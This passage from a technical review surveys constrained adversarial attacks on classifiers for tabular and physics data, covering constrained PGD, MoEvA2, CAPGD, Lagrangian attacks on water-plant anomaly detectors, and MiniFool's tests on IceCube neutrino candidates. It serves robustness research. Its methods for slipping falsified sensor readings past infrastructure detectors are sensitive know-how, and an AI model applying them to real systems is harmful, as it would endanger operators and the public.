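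This method, called alternating projections, converges whenever the sets are convex and share a point. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Linear equations, range limits and norm budgets all define convex sets. The method reaches a valid point, but not necessarily the one nearest to the start. Dykstra's algorithm, a variant that stores a correction for each set and reapplies it in the next round, converges to the nearest valid point.

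If an attack stops after a few rounds, only the last condition it enforced holds exactly, so it is better to enforce the condition with no tolerance last. That is usually the range limit, since a sum of noisy readings may be slightly off.

The attack can also shorten the whole step. If the original input and the altered one both satisfy a set of linear equations, so does every point between them. In the example, half the step leads from (0.05, 0.95) straight to (0, 1). But one feature already at its limit can block the entire step. In a neutrino image with thousands of dark pixels, almost any step would lower at least one of them below zero. The attack would then have to hold those pixels fixed and project again, much as ConAML does with its inequalities.

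None of this holds for curved constraints. Suppose a feature $z$ must equal $xy$, and an attack moves from (1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 4). Both points are valid, but the halfway point, (1.5, 1.5, 2.5), is not, because $xy$ is 2.25 there.

### Penalties and repair for nonlinear relations

Simonetto and colleagues developed constrained PGD for equations between features. The user writes each condition, and a program translates it into a penalty that is zero when the input satisfies the condition and grows with the violation.

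| Condition | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a=b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a\le b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ |
| $a$ must be one of several listed values | distance from $a$ to the nearest listed value |
| two conditions must both hold | sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two conditions must hold | the smaller of their penalties |

For Kirchhoff's law the penalty is $\lvert m_1-m_2-m_3\rvert$, and for a massless particle it is $\lvert E^2-p^2\rvert$. The attack then maximises the model's loss minus the sum of the penalties $q_i$:

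$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(R\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L-\textstyle\sum_i\nabla_x q_i\big)\big)\Big)$$

Here $R$ is a repair function, which handles conditions that the gradient cannot, and $\Pi$ returns the result to the norm budget.

It is hard to choose how much weight to give the penalty relative to the loss. The earlier classifier of meter readings has the score $(m_2-4)+10\,(m_1-m_2-m_3)$. If the attack's loss is simply minus the score, lowering the first reading by 0.1 raises the loss by 1 and the penalty by only 0.1. Breaking the law therefore helps the attack unless the penalty has a weight above 10. For a real network, nobody knows the right weight in advance, and it depends on the units. Measuring energies in thousandths of the original unit would multiply the penalty $\lvert E^2-p^2\rvert$ by a million.

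Even with a good penalty weight, steps of fixed size jump back and forth across the surface of valid inputs without landing on it. When an equation gives one feature as a formula in the others, repair solves this by recomputing that feature. In the earlier example of a massless particle, the attack lowered the energy to 4.9 and raised the momentum to (3.1, 4.1, 0). Repair would replace the energy with the length of the new momentum vector, 5.14.

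That input is valid, but the attack computed its step for a lower energy and the repair raised the energy above its original value, so the change may now work against the attack. Li and colleagues suggest a similar method for nonlinear relations, in which the attacker changes the independent readings and then computes the others. In both cases a better gradient would include the effect of each independent feature on the dependent ones. For the particle, the slope with respect to the first momentum component would be $\partial L/\partial p_1+(p_1/E)\,\partial L/\partial E$, where the second term accounts for the energy that comes with the extra momentum.

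Repair can also fail when equations share a feature, because recomputing it to satisfy one equation can break another. The 2024 version enforces equations of the form "feature equals formula", as well as ranges and data types, but does not guarantee that other relations hold.

The formula above repairs the input and then enforces the norm budget, but shrinking a repaired input can break a nonlinear equation such as $z=xy$. In their improved 2024 attack, Simonetto and colleagues repair the input last. The attack's outputs satisfy the repaired equations but may exceed the budget, so a final check discards those that do.

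### Searching without gradients

MoEvA2, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced alongside constrained PGD, is an evolutionary search. It starts with many copies of the original input, which satisfies the constraints because it comes from a real object. In each generation, the algorithm combines pairs of candidates, changes some features at random, and scores the results on the model's probability for the original class, the size of the perturbation, and the total penalty. It favours candidates that no other candidate beats on all three, so it doesn't need a weight between loss and penalty. The search also works with models that have no usable gradient, such as random forests.

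The original tests on neural networks used the loan and botnet data described earlier. The equation for a loan's monthly instalment is nonlinear, like the one that links a particle's energy, momentum and mass. The botnet data have 360 relations between features, most of them linear. Each table cell gives the percentages of inputs for which the attack found a valid example, a misclassified example, and an example that was both.

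| Attack | Loans: valid, misclassified, both | Botnet: valid, misclassified, both |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0, 22.2, 0 | 0, 100, 0 |
| PGD followed by a constraint solver | 2.4, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |
| Constrained PGD | 61.7, 22.0, 9.9 | 0, 17.6, 0 |
| MoEvA2 | 100, 99.9, 97.5 | 100, 100, 100 |

The second row shows that repairing an input only at the end can undo the attack. The solver looked for a valid input close to each PGD example. On the botnet data it always found one, but none of those inputs still fooled the model. An attack has to account for the constraints during the search. Constrained PGD did so with limited success, since it often satisfied the constraints on one loan and fooled the model on another.

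MoEvA2 was much less effective against random forests, with success rates of 41.5% for loans, 39.3% for malware, 31.9% for phishing addresses and 5.4% for botnet traffic. The alternative attack reached 8.5% for phishing addresses and 0% for the other three.

By 2024 Simonetto and colleagues had traced the weakness of constrained PGD partly to its fixed schedule of step sizes. Their version, CAPGD, starts with large steps and halves them when the objective stops improving. It also carries over part of the previous step and repairs the input in every iteration. It runs from two starting points, the original input and a random one nearby. Constrained Adaptive Attack runs CAPGD first, then uses MoEvA2 on the inputs where CAPGD failed.

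They measured robust accuracy, the percentage of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, and counted invalid examples as failed attacks. The table gives the results for TabNet, one of the five network designs they tested. LowProFool is a gradient attack on tabular data that ignores relations between features.

| Attack on TabNet | Phishing | Loans | Botnet | Intensive care |
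|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 67.4 | 96.1 | 79.7 |
| LowProFool | 93.4 | 67.4 | 96.1 | 79.7 |
| Constrained PGD | 88.5 | 67.4 | 96.1 | 76.0 |
| CAPGD | 19.3 | 6.3 | 96.1 | 10.2 |
| MoEvA2 | 17.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.9 |
| Constrained Adaptive Attack | 11.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

Before CAPGD, someone testing TabNet with gradient attacks would have judged it almost perfectly robust. The botnet column shows that the same mistake is still possible, since every gradient attack failed there but the evolutionary search fooled TabNet every time. Two of the other four designs withstood every attack on the botnet data at the standard settings. A third was still 94.0% accurate after 100 generations of search, but its accuracy fell to zero after 1,000.

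Varying the budget shows that these attacks miss valid examples. A larger budget contains every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a perfect attack would never weaken as the budget grew. But on the loan data, raising the budget from 1 to 5 increased the robust accuracy of one design from 38.5% to 48.9%. Simonetto and colleagues warn that their range limits and relations can contradict each other at large budgets, which produces invalid examples.

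Removing the repair step from CAPGD raised TabNet's robust accuracy on the loan data from 6.3% to 30.4%, making the attack less effective. The removal barely changed the result on the phishing data, where the relations are inequalities and if-then rules. Repair is probably worth including in attacks on scientific data with exact equations.

### Adjusting the penalties during the search

*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, an October 2025 paper by Nishad and colleagues, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification and satisfies every constraint, adjusting the weights during the search.

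The method, an augmented Lagrangian, attaches two terms to each constraint. For an equation with residual $r$, these are $\lambda r+\tfrac12\rho r^2$, where $\rho$ is the penalty weight and $\lambda$ is a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts. Suppose that breaking the equation raises the attack's objective by 10 per unit of residual. With only the squared penalty and $\rho=100$, the attack would settle where $10=100\,r$, at a residual of 0.1. Reducing the residual to 0.001 would require $\rho=10{,}000$, and a penalty that steep makes gradient steps unstable.

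The multiplier avoids this. After the first round, the algorithm adds $\rho r=10$ to $\lambda$. The term $\lambda r$ then exactly cancels the benefit of the violation, and the residual falls to zero with $\rho$ still at 100. On a real network the benefit changes from point to point, so driving the residual to zero takes many rounds.

The algorithm alternates between changing the perturbation by one gradient step and raising the multiplier of every constraint that the input violates. The multipliers of satisfied inequalities shrink towards zero. At regular intervals, the algorithm also increases the penalty weights, up to a cap of about 10,000. It treats misclassification as one more constraint with its own multiplier, so the attack needs no fixed weighting between fooling the model and satisfying the other constraints.

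This is the constraint-aware attack that the earlier table compared with PGD. Nishad and colleagues also ran MoEvA2 on the two water systems, both working, scaled-down installations. With 300 iterations and a small population, MoEvA2 nearly matched the new attack on the treatment plant, at 89.0% against 91.2%, but reached only 3.8% on the distribution network, against 25.6%. When both attacks had more iterations and MoEvA2 had a population ten times larger, the gap on the distribution network almost disappeared, with 28.8% against 28.0%. The new attack was still much faster in that comparison, taking about 6 milliseconds per step, while MoEvA2 took more than 570. On loan applications, the larger MoEvA2 search was clearly better, at 69.4% against 56.6%.

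They also computed universal perturbations, where the attacker adds the same change to every input. They learned each one from up to 400 normal records and tested it on 3,000 others.

| Universal attack | Water treatment | Water distribution | Time for each system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Adversarial Perturbation | 49.6% | 12.2% | about 3 seconds |
| ConAML | 10.7% | 1.1% | 7 to 8 minutes |
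| Universal attack without constraints | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5 to 7 minutes |

ConAML processes the records one at a time, and the gradients of different records often push the perturbation in opposite directions. The new attack combines all records in one objective. Li and colleagues designed ConAML to hide false data from the detector, but the perturbations in this comparison started from normal readings, so a success is a false alarm. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well ConAML serves its original purpose.

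### Constraints learned from data

Nishad and colleagues found their linear relation for the two water systems by stacking the normal readings into a matrix, with one row per record, and looking for coefficients $c$ that make the weighted sum of the readings close to zero in every row. For three meters with the readings (8, 5, 3), (9, 5, 4) and (7, 4, 3), the only solution, apart from its multiples, is $c=(1,-1,-1)$. This means that the first reading equals the sum of the other two, which is Kirchhoff's law. For the treatment plant, the average weighted sum was 0.0098 for normal records and 0.169 for anomalous ones, so the relation captures something about normal operation.

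But it captures much less than the underlying laws would. Large systems have many such solutions, and Nishad and colleagues suggest adding them up to get a single constraint. Violations can then cancel out. If one junction gains a unit of water and another loses one, the sum is still zero. The test also has only an upper limit, so a large negative sum passes. That limit is too strict for ordinary data because it is one standard deviation above the mean, and about 16% of records would fail if the sums followed a bell curve.

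The data may also fit rules that aren't physical laws. If a backup pump never ran during the recording, its flow was always zero, and "this flow is zero" fits the data as well as the conservation of water does. An attack that obeys this learned rule would never change that sensor's reading and could miss a real weakness. A search for weighted sums also can't find a nonlinear relation such as $E^2=p^2$ unless someone adds the squares as features.

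Sheatsley and colleagues learn logical rules instead of equations. Their algorithm starts with every rule it can express and deletes each one that any real record violates. If two valves are both open in some records and both closed in all the others, the algorithm deletes "at least one is open" and "at least one is closed", and the surviving rules say that the valves always match. This may be a real constraint, or it may be that nobody happened to open one valve alone. A constraint solver then changes the features of an adversarial example until it satisfies the surviving rules or exceeds the budget.

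Sheatsley and colleagues prove that this approach has a trade-off. A set of rules strict enough to rule out every invalid input accepts only the records it was learned from. Looser rules accept new valid inputs but also some invalid ones. They chose the loosest rules their method could learn, to describe the least restricted attacker. A known conservation law avoids this trade-off because it also holds for states that no one has recorded.

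More flexible models can learn curved relations. In *Ripple Perturbations Through Structure*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) train neural networks to predict each feature from the features that seem to determine it. When the attack changes one feature, it also updates everything that depends on it, and the gradient accounts for these updates. In one artificial dataset, the second feature is twice the first, and the third is the second plus half the first, apart from some noise. Raising the first by 0.1 raises the second by about 0.2 and the third by about 0.25.

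The researchers wrote the equations for this dataset, so they could measure how far each attack strayed from those equations. The average deviation was 0.14 for their attack and 1.59 for CAPGD, but CAPGD reduced the model's accuracy further, to 8.3% compared with 13.9%. On another dataset, where the features influence each other in a loop, the deviation of their attack rose to 0.64. Many physical laws are hard to use with this approach. Kirchhoff's law, for example, relates three currents without making any of them the cause of the others.

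A wrong model of the relations between features can go unnoticed if an attack is judged only by its success rate. Zhou and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the learned dependencies, so that causes became effects. On one dataset the attack kept the target model's accuracy below 35% even as the deviation from the true equations rose to 9.2 and the data became largely impossible.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier attack by other researchers. That attack passed its examples through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal readings. On the simulated power grid, the neural detector missed all of these examples, but over 90% of them violated the grid's equations, so the ordinary consistency check would have removed them.

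Constraints work best when they draw on both known laws and data. For the water-treatment plant, Li and colleagues derived three inequalities from the layout of the pipes, checked that all the normal records satisfied them, and had the plant's managers confirm them. They still needed data to set the tolerance for imbalance, which they made twice the largest imbalance on record. An attack can therefore produce readings twice as unbalanced as any the plant showed in normal operation.

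## Weighting changes by measurement uncertainty

Equations rule out impossible combinations of features, but they rarely limit how far one measured value can plausibly move. A detector might measure a jet's momentum to within 5% and its angle to within 0.1%, but conservation laws don't include these uncertainties. MiniFool, which particle and neutrino physicists published in November 2025, includes measurement uncertainties in its objective.

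### The cost function

MiniFool looks for the altered input $x$ that minimises

$$\lambda=\eta+\beta\,(f-g)^2,\qquad \eta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(x_i-x_i^0)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $x^0$ is the original input, $N$ is the number of features, $f$ is the network's score for the altered input and $g$ is the score the attacker wants. The term $\eta$ is the mean squared change, with each feature's change divided by its measurement uncertainty. The other term grows as the score moves away from the target, and $\beta$ sets its weight. This is the old minimisation form of an attack, with a separate scale for each feature.

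Suppose an attack changes a jet's momentum by 5 GeV and its angle by 0.02, and the uncertainties are 5 GeV and 0.01. The changes are one $\sigma$ and two $\sigma$, so $\eta=(1+4)/2=2.5$, and most of $\eta$ comes from the angle. Euclidean distance would depend almost entirely on the momentum change.

This formula treats the measurement errors as independent. A second version allows for errors that occur together:

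$$\eta=\frac1N\,(x-x^0)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-x^0)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the squared uncertainties on its diagonal, and its other entries describe how the errors of two features vary together. Suppose two neighbouring sensors share most of their sources of error, giving their errors a correlation of 0.9. Raising both readings by one $\sigma$ gives $\eta=0.53$. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives $\eta=10$, because the sensors rarely err in opposite directions. The simpler formula gives 1 in both cases.

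MiniFool finds the minimum with Adam, an optimiser mostly used to train neural networks. Adam keeps running averages of each feature's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so it changes features with large and small gradients in steps of similar size. The search is slower than FGSM, and MiniFool's developers say this limits it to fairly small samples for now.

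The attack parameter $s$ multiplies all the uncertainties, so $\sigma_i=s\,\sigma_i^0$, where $\sigma_i^0$ is the experimenters' estimate. At $s=1$ the attack uses that estimate, and at $s=2$ it doubles it. Repeating the attack for many values of $s$ shows where the network's decision flips. This doesn't require the correct answer, so the method also works on real, unlabelled measurements.

### The attack on a linear score

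For a linear score, one can find the minimum by hand. Let $w$ be the score's gradient and $\delta=x-x^0$ the perturbation, so the score changes from $f_0$ to $f_a=f_0+w^\top\delta$. At the minimum the slope of the cost is zero in every direction, which gives

$$\delta=-\beta N\,(f_a-g)\,\Sigma w$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ and using $w^\top\delta=f_a-f_0$ leads to

$$f_a-g=\frac{f_0-g}{1+\beta N\,w^\top\Sigma w}$$

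The attack therefore shrinks the gap between the score and its target by a fixed factor. The quantity $w^\top\Sigma w$ is the variance that random measurement errors would produce in the score, so a score that noise barely affects is also hard to attack. If the errors are independent, the attack changes feature $i$ in proportion to $\sigma_i^2w_i$. If two features have the same slope and one has twice the uncertainty, the attack moves the more uncertain one four times as far.

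Writing $V$ for the value of $w^\top\Sigma w$ at $s=1$, the score reaches a decision threshold $t$ when

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{f_0-t}{(t-g)\,\beta N V}}$$

If 100 independent features each change the score by 0.01 when they move by one $\sigma$, then $V=100\times0.01^2=0.01$. With $\beta=1$, a starting score of 1, a target of 0 and a threshold of 0.5, the decision flips at $s=1$, where every feature has moved by half a $\sigma$. The score would fall only to 0.8 at $s=0.5$, and to 0.2 at $s=2$.

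The cost function also limits how implausible the result can be. The attack could always leave the input alone, at a cost of $\beta(f_0-g)^2$. The minimum can't cost more than that, and neither term can be negative, so

$$\eta\le\beta\,(f_0-g)^2$$

This holds for any network, as long as the search does not end with a higher cost than it started with. For scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, the root-mean-square change never exceeds one scaled $\sigma$. For a linear score, $\eta$ never exceeds a quarter of the bound, which corresponds to the half $\sigma$ in the example. But the bound applies only to the mean, so with 10,000 features, one could in principle change by 100 $\sigma$ if the others did not change.

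The mean also makes $s$ depend on the number of features. If the example's dataset gains 300 features that don't affect the score, the variance $V$ stays the same but $N$ rises from 100 to 400, so the decision flips at $s=0.5$ instead of 1. The classifier looks twice as fragile, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Quadrupling $\beta$ has the same effect. Values of $s$ are therefore comparable between events that go through the same network with the same settings, but much less so between networks.

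Real classifiers add a complication because their scores flatten out near 0 and 1. Suppose that the log-odds, the logarithm of $f/(1-f)$, rather than the score, is linear, again with 100 features and $\beta=1$. The original score is 0.99. If random errors would shift the log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.6, a search that follows the slope downhill stops almost at once, at a score of 0.98, and the attack fails. If the standard deviation is 0.7, the search continues to 0.42 and the attack succeeds.

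For an original score of 0.999, the search can miss solutions that exist. Flipping the decision minimizes the objective once the standard deviation reaches 0.8, but the slope near the starting point is so flat that the search stays there until the standard deviation is about 1.9. The event then appears to withstand errors more than twice as large as it really does. Adam may avoid getting stuck in some of these cases because its steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient. Flek and colleagues also offer a version of their 2026 attack that uses the log-odds, partly to avoid the flat slope.

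### Seven tau-neutrino candidates

The physicists first developed MiniFool to test a discovery. *Observation of Seven Astrophysical Tau Neutrino Candidates with IceCube* (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, 2024) reported seven events in 9.7 years of data, against an expected background of 0.5 events. A tau neutrino can produce two bursts of light, one where it hits the ice and one where the resulting tau particle decays. At these energies the bursts are typically only 10 to 20 metres apart. An electron neutrino produces a single burst, and MiniFool attacks the network used to distinguish the two patterns. A score of 1 means a tau neutrino, and all seven candidates scored at least 0.99.

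MiniFool changes only the lit pixels and assumes an uncertainty of 10% of the recorded amplitude in each. The target score for the seven candidates is 0. At $s=1$, one of them flips to a score far below 1. The other six stay close to 1 and flip only near $s=10$. The assumed uncertainty there is about 100% of each pixel's signal, and the experiment rules out errors that large.

Simulated events, whose true identity is known, fall into the same two groups. Electron neutrinos that the network mistakes for tau neutrinos typically flip at $s$ of about 1 or less, while real tau neutrinos need much larger values. The score alone does not separate these groups because both pass the same strict selection, so $s$ helps tell them apart. The fragile candidate behaves like the misclassified electron neutrinos.

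One such event among seven fits the expected background. With an average of 0.5 background events, there is a 39% chance of at least one. Abbasi and colleagues also estimated the chance that each candidate is a real tau neutrino as 90–92% for two and 94–95% for the other five. The chances that the candidates are not tau neutrinos add up to about half an event.

The probability that the fragile candidate is background depends on how often real tau neutrinos also flip. Suppose every background event flips at $s=1$, along with 5% of the real ones. The collaboration expected 6.4 real events, so about 0.3 real events and 0.5 background events would flip, and the candidate would have a 60% chance of being background. If 20% of real events flipped, the chance would be below 30%. Neither case undermines the discovery, because its statistical significance already accounts for the expected background.

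The collaboration had run its own tests before MiniFool existed. Abbasi and colleagues multiplied the light in 8,175 background events by random factors within the expected uncertainties, sometimes for single sensors and sometimes for whole layers of ice or strings of sensors. In about 30 million trials, the probability that a background event turned into a signal event was at most 2 in 100,000 for each of the five patterns. For the seven candidates, the probability of turning from signal into background was about 0.3%.

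They also attacked the candidates with an algorithm based on DeepFool. It could move only one of the seven out of the signal region, and this required an average change of at least 2.5% over all pixels, which they considered well outside their uncertainties. When they attacked 634 simulated electron neutrinos, allowing uncertainties of up to 10% per pixel, only one came to look like a tau neutrino.

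A figure of 2.5% seems small next to MiniFool's 10%, because independent errors of 10% in every pixel would change the pixels by 8% on average. The two assessments are hard to compare, though, because a perturbation's plausibility depends on more than its size. An attack also sets the direction of every change, whereas real errors would match those directions only by chance.

### Many small changes in the same direction

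The MiniFool paper uses p-values to test whether its perturbations are plausible. In one example, the network had given a simulated electron neutrino a score of 0.991 for being a tau neutrino, and an attack with $s=0.1$ lowered the score to 0.141. Each pixel's p-value is the probability that a random error with the full 10% uncertainty would be at least as large as the change. The smallest was 2.8%, which corresponds to 2.2 $\sigma$ and is unremarkable among so many pixels. Combining all the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms, gave an overall p-value of 1.

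A combined p-value of 1 is weak evidence that the changes are plausible, as a calculation not in the MiniFool paper shows. In the earlier example, 100 independent and equally influential features each move by 0.5 $\sigma$ in the direction that lowers the score. Random errors exceed 0.5 $\sigma$ about 62% of the time, so each change looks harmless.

If shifting one feature by one $\sigma$ changes the score by $u$, the attack changes it by $100\times0.5\,u=50u$. Random errors mostly cancel, as in the earlier FGSM example, so their combined effect has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{100}\,u=10u$, and the attack moves the score by five standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, random noise has about a 3 in 10 million chance of shifting the score at least that far against the decision.

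Fisher's method, which detects changes that are too large and ignores their direction, gives a combined p-value of 1 to ten decimal places for the same 100 changes. A result this close to 1 means that the changes are smaller than real noise would be. About 32 of 100 random errors would exceed one $\sigma$, but none of these changes do.

Earlier work on images found the same gap between random and deliberate changes. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), a linear classifier with $d$ features can tolerate random noise about $\sqrt d$ times larger than the smallest perturbation that fools it. With 100 features, the factor is 10. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses this relation in reverse, calculating an input's distance from a linear model's decision boundary from the model's error rate in noise. If noise with a standard deviation of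 0.1 per feature fools a linear image classifier 1% of the time, there is an adversarial example at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance.

The same reasoning converts $s$ into a probability. With the settings of the linear example, flipping an event at $s$ requires a shift of $s\sqrt N/2$ standard deviations. If the attack can change 1,000 pixels, a flip at $s=1$ corresponds to 16 standard deviations, and a flip at $s=10$ to 158. Independent random errors would essentially never cause either flip. So a flip at $s=1$ does not mean that ordinary noise could have changed the decision, even though the pixel changes are within the measurement uncertainties on average.

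A test by Abbasi and colleagues fits this picture. They varied the candidates' pixel values at random by 10%, with 10,000 trials per event. Only one event left the signal region, in about 2.1% of its trials. If the random variation alone caused this, that event lies about two standard deviations from the threshold. In the linear example with 1,000 pixels, it would flip at $s\approx0.13$. MiniFool's fragile candidate, which may be the same event, also flips at values of $s$ below 1.

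To compare an attack's effect on a real network with that of measurement noise, one can add random noise with the assumed uncertainties to the original input a few thousand times, record the scores, and compare their spread with the shift the attack produced. This needs no gradients and takes far less work than the attack itself.

### Errors that features share

The figure of 3 in 10 million assumes independent errors, but detector errors are often shared. For example, if a sensor is 10% less efficient than in the simulation, every pixel from it is too dark. The table repeats the calculation for 100 features whose errors are equally correlated with each other. It assumes that a shared error pushes every feature in the direction that lowers the score.

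| Correlation between errors | Attack's shift, in standard deviations | Probability of a shift at least as large |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 2 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small for most experiments to measure, yet it raises the probability almost 700-fold. With a correlation of 0.1, the attack could easily happen in a real detector. The covariance version of $\eta$ accounts for this effect of correlation. In the example, $N\eta$ is the square of the value in the middle column, so it falls from 25 to 2.3 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.1.

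Shared errors can also make an attack less plausible. Suppose the attack has to raise half the features and lower the other half. A shared error moves all the features the same way, so its effects on the score cancel. With a correlation of 0.1, the attack's shift is 5.3 standard deviations, and its probability drops below 1 in 10 million. The IceCube network probably lies between these extremes. Abbasi and colleagues mapped how each candidate's score responds to light at each pixel, and the maps contain both regions where more light raises the score and regions where it lowers it.

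MiniFool's test on IceCube data treated the pixels' errors as independent. Each event's three images come from 180 sensors, so an attack restricted to errors in sensor efficiency would have only 180 factors to adjust, far fewer than if it could change each lit pixel separately.

### Jets and handwritten digits

MiniFool's developers also attacked DeepJet, a network that the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider uses to recognise jets from b-quarks. It takes more than 600 inputs, including momenta, angles, particle counts and yes-or-no flags. The developers trained it on simulated jets and attacked a million others. They measured performance by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the network scores a random b-jet higher than a random jet of another kind (0.5 for guessing).

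| Attack parameter $s$ | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.932 |
| 0.0002 | almost 0.932 |
| 0.0003 | 0.887 |
| 1 | 0.752 |

Above $s=0.03$ the performance fell only slightly further, towards the limit of 0.752. Attacking a million jets takes a lot of computation, so the search was limited to ten steps per jet. A longer search might well reduce performance further at the same $s$.

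The developers could not easily work out the uncertainties of more than 600 inputs, so they rescaled the inputs to a common size and set every uncertainty to 1. This makes $s$ a fraction of each input's typical scale, with no physical meaning. Suppose jet momenta are spread over about 50 GeV with an error of 5 GeV, and angles over about 1 with an error of 0.001. At $s=0.01$, the scaled uncertainty would be a tenth of the real error for the momentum and ten times the real error for the angle. Flek and colleagues in 2026 instead assumed uncertainties of 2% for momenta and 0.1% for angles, and did not let the attack change electric charges.

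The developers conclude that DeepJet is very robust to changes below 0.02% of the rescaled inputs. That threshold seems worryingly low compared with measurement errors of a few per cent, but it is low partly because adversarial changes are coordinated. In a linear score with 600 equally influential inputs, changes of 0.03% that all push the score in the same direction have the same effect as random changes of about 0.7%. Without realistic uncertainties for each input, we cannot tell whether DeepJet is fragile in a way that matters to the experiment.

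Comparing jets within the same test avoids this problem, because the same arbitrary scale applies to all of them. The developers selected 200 jets that DeepJet had identified as b-jets with at least 87% confidence, half of them correctly. With up to 1,000 steps per jet, the misidentified ones tended to flip at smaller $s$, as in the IceCube simulation.

The same pattern appeared on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where about 80% of the misclassified images became correctly classified under attack. When a network mistakes a 4 for a 9, the correct digit usually has the second-highest score, so a small change to the image is enough to make it the highest.

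Using the attack to correct a classifier's answers would still be a mistake. Suppose a network gets 9,800 of 10,000 images right, and someone replaces every answer that flips at a small $s$. If this corrects 80% of the 200 errors but also changes 2% of the correct answers, it fixes 160 answers and spoils 196. A low $s$ is better used to pick out events for a closer look.

### What the cost gets wrong

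MiniFool penalizes implausible changes, but it imposes no conservation law in any of these tests. Take the earlier massless particle, with energy 5 and momentum (3, 4, 0), and suppose each non-zero value has an uncertainty of 5%. The step of 0.1 per value that made its squared mass negative has a penalty of only $\eta=0.28$. Scaling energy and momentum up together by 10% has a penalty of $\eta=4$, even though the result is another valid massless particle.

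The covariance version could enforce exact linear equations. If the errors always satisfy the equations, $\Sigma$ has no variance in any direction that would break them. The perturbation in the linear case is proportional to $\Sigma w$, so it satisfies the equations too. If $\Sigma=\sigma^2P$, where $P$ is the projector from the previous section, the attack moves along the projected gradient. Such a matrix has no inverse, so a program would have to compute $\eta$ from the independent features only. Nonlinear equations would still need repair or a penalty.

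The 10% rule penalizes some realistic errors far too heavily. Suppose a sensor records a pulse of 10 photoelectrons in one 3.3-nanosecond pixel, and a timing error moves the pulse to the next pixel, which was dark. The first pixel loses all its light, which the rule counts as a change of 10 $\sigma$. The rule gives the dark pixel an uncertainty of zero, so the attack cannot add any light there. Yet Abbasi and colleagues put the timing uncertainty from the ice at about 20 nanoseconds over 100 metres. They had to test such shifts separately, and found that candidates left the signal region only when pixels moved by more than about 100 nanoseconds.

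The 10% rule also directs the attack to the wrong pixels if random fluctuations in photon counts matter. A pixel that recorded one photoelectron gets an uncertainty of 0.1, although the count could easily have been zero or two. The score is most sensitive to light at the leading and trailing edges of an event, where pixels tend to be faint. Since each change is proportional to $\sigma_i^2$ in the linear case, raising the uncertainty from 0.1 to 1 would make the change to such a pixel about 100 times as large for the same slope and remaining gap. An attack that included counting noise would therefore concentrate much more on the edges, and might flip some of the six sturdy candidates well below $s=10$.

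## Keeping distributions and correlations intact across a dataset

An attack that keeps the changes to each event within measurement uncertainties can still visibly shift the distributions of a whole dataset. Three attacks published between January 2025 and May 2026 therefore also constrain the dataset as a whole.

### What physicists compare

Physicists compare simulated with real data mostly in control regions, parts of the data where the signal is rare and they understand the other processes well. According to Bechtle and colleagues, hundreds of separate studies estimate the effects of known flaws, and physicists cross-check by comparing marginal distributions and linear correlations. A linear correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two features follow a straight-line relation. The checks rarely go further than a few two-dimensional distributions.

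PGD fails even the simplest of these checks. Saala attacked a jet classifier with PGD in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, and a χ² test comparing the histograms before and after the attack always gave a p-value of 0. The test sums the squared differences between matching bins, each divided by its expected variance.

An attack can still pass checks on marginal distributions and correlations, because these do not determine how three or more features behave together. Suppose three features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and their product is always 1 in signal events and −1 in background events. Every feature then has the same marginal distribution in both classes, and every pair of features is independent, so comparing marginal distributions and correlations cannot distinguish the classes. A network that multiplies the three features classifies every event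 correctly. Flipping the sign of the third feature in every event makes the network misclassify all of them, without changing any marginal distribution or correlation.

### Shuffling features between events

The Random Distribution Shuffle Attack (RDSA) requires no gradients and preserves only marginal distributions. In *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*, Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) first make a finely binned histogram of each feature over the whole dataset. For each event, the algorithm picks a set number of features at random and replaces each one with a value drawn from its histogram, so common values are drawn more often than rare ones. It then runs the model on the altered event and stops if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise it draws new values, up to 100 times.

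They tested RDSA on six datasets. It shuffled only features with many distinct values, because resampling categories can distort their distributions.

| Dataset | Features | Most features shuffled | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs bosons that decay invisibly | 8 | 8 | 210 |
| Jets from top quarks or W bosons | 87 | 87 | 59,263 |
| Rain in Australia | 21 | 9 | 1,421 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 560 | 111,514 |
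| Human activity from phone sensors | 561 | 548 | 82,902 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 153 | 33 | 65,093 |

The fooling ratio, here the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turned into errors, rose with the number of shuffled features on all six. On the jets, it reached levels comparable to LowProFool's, but LowProFool, the gradient attack on tabular data, drastically distorted some of the distributions.

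To measure the distortion, Flek and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance between the original histogram $p$ and the new one $q$:

$$D_{JS}=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}},\qquad m_k=\tfrac12(p_k+q_k)$$

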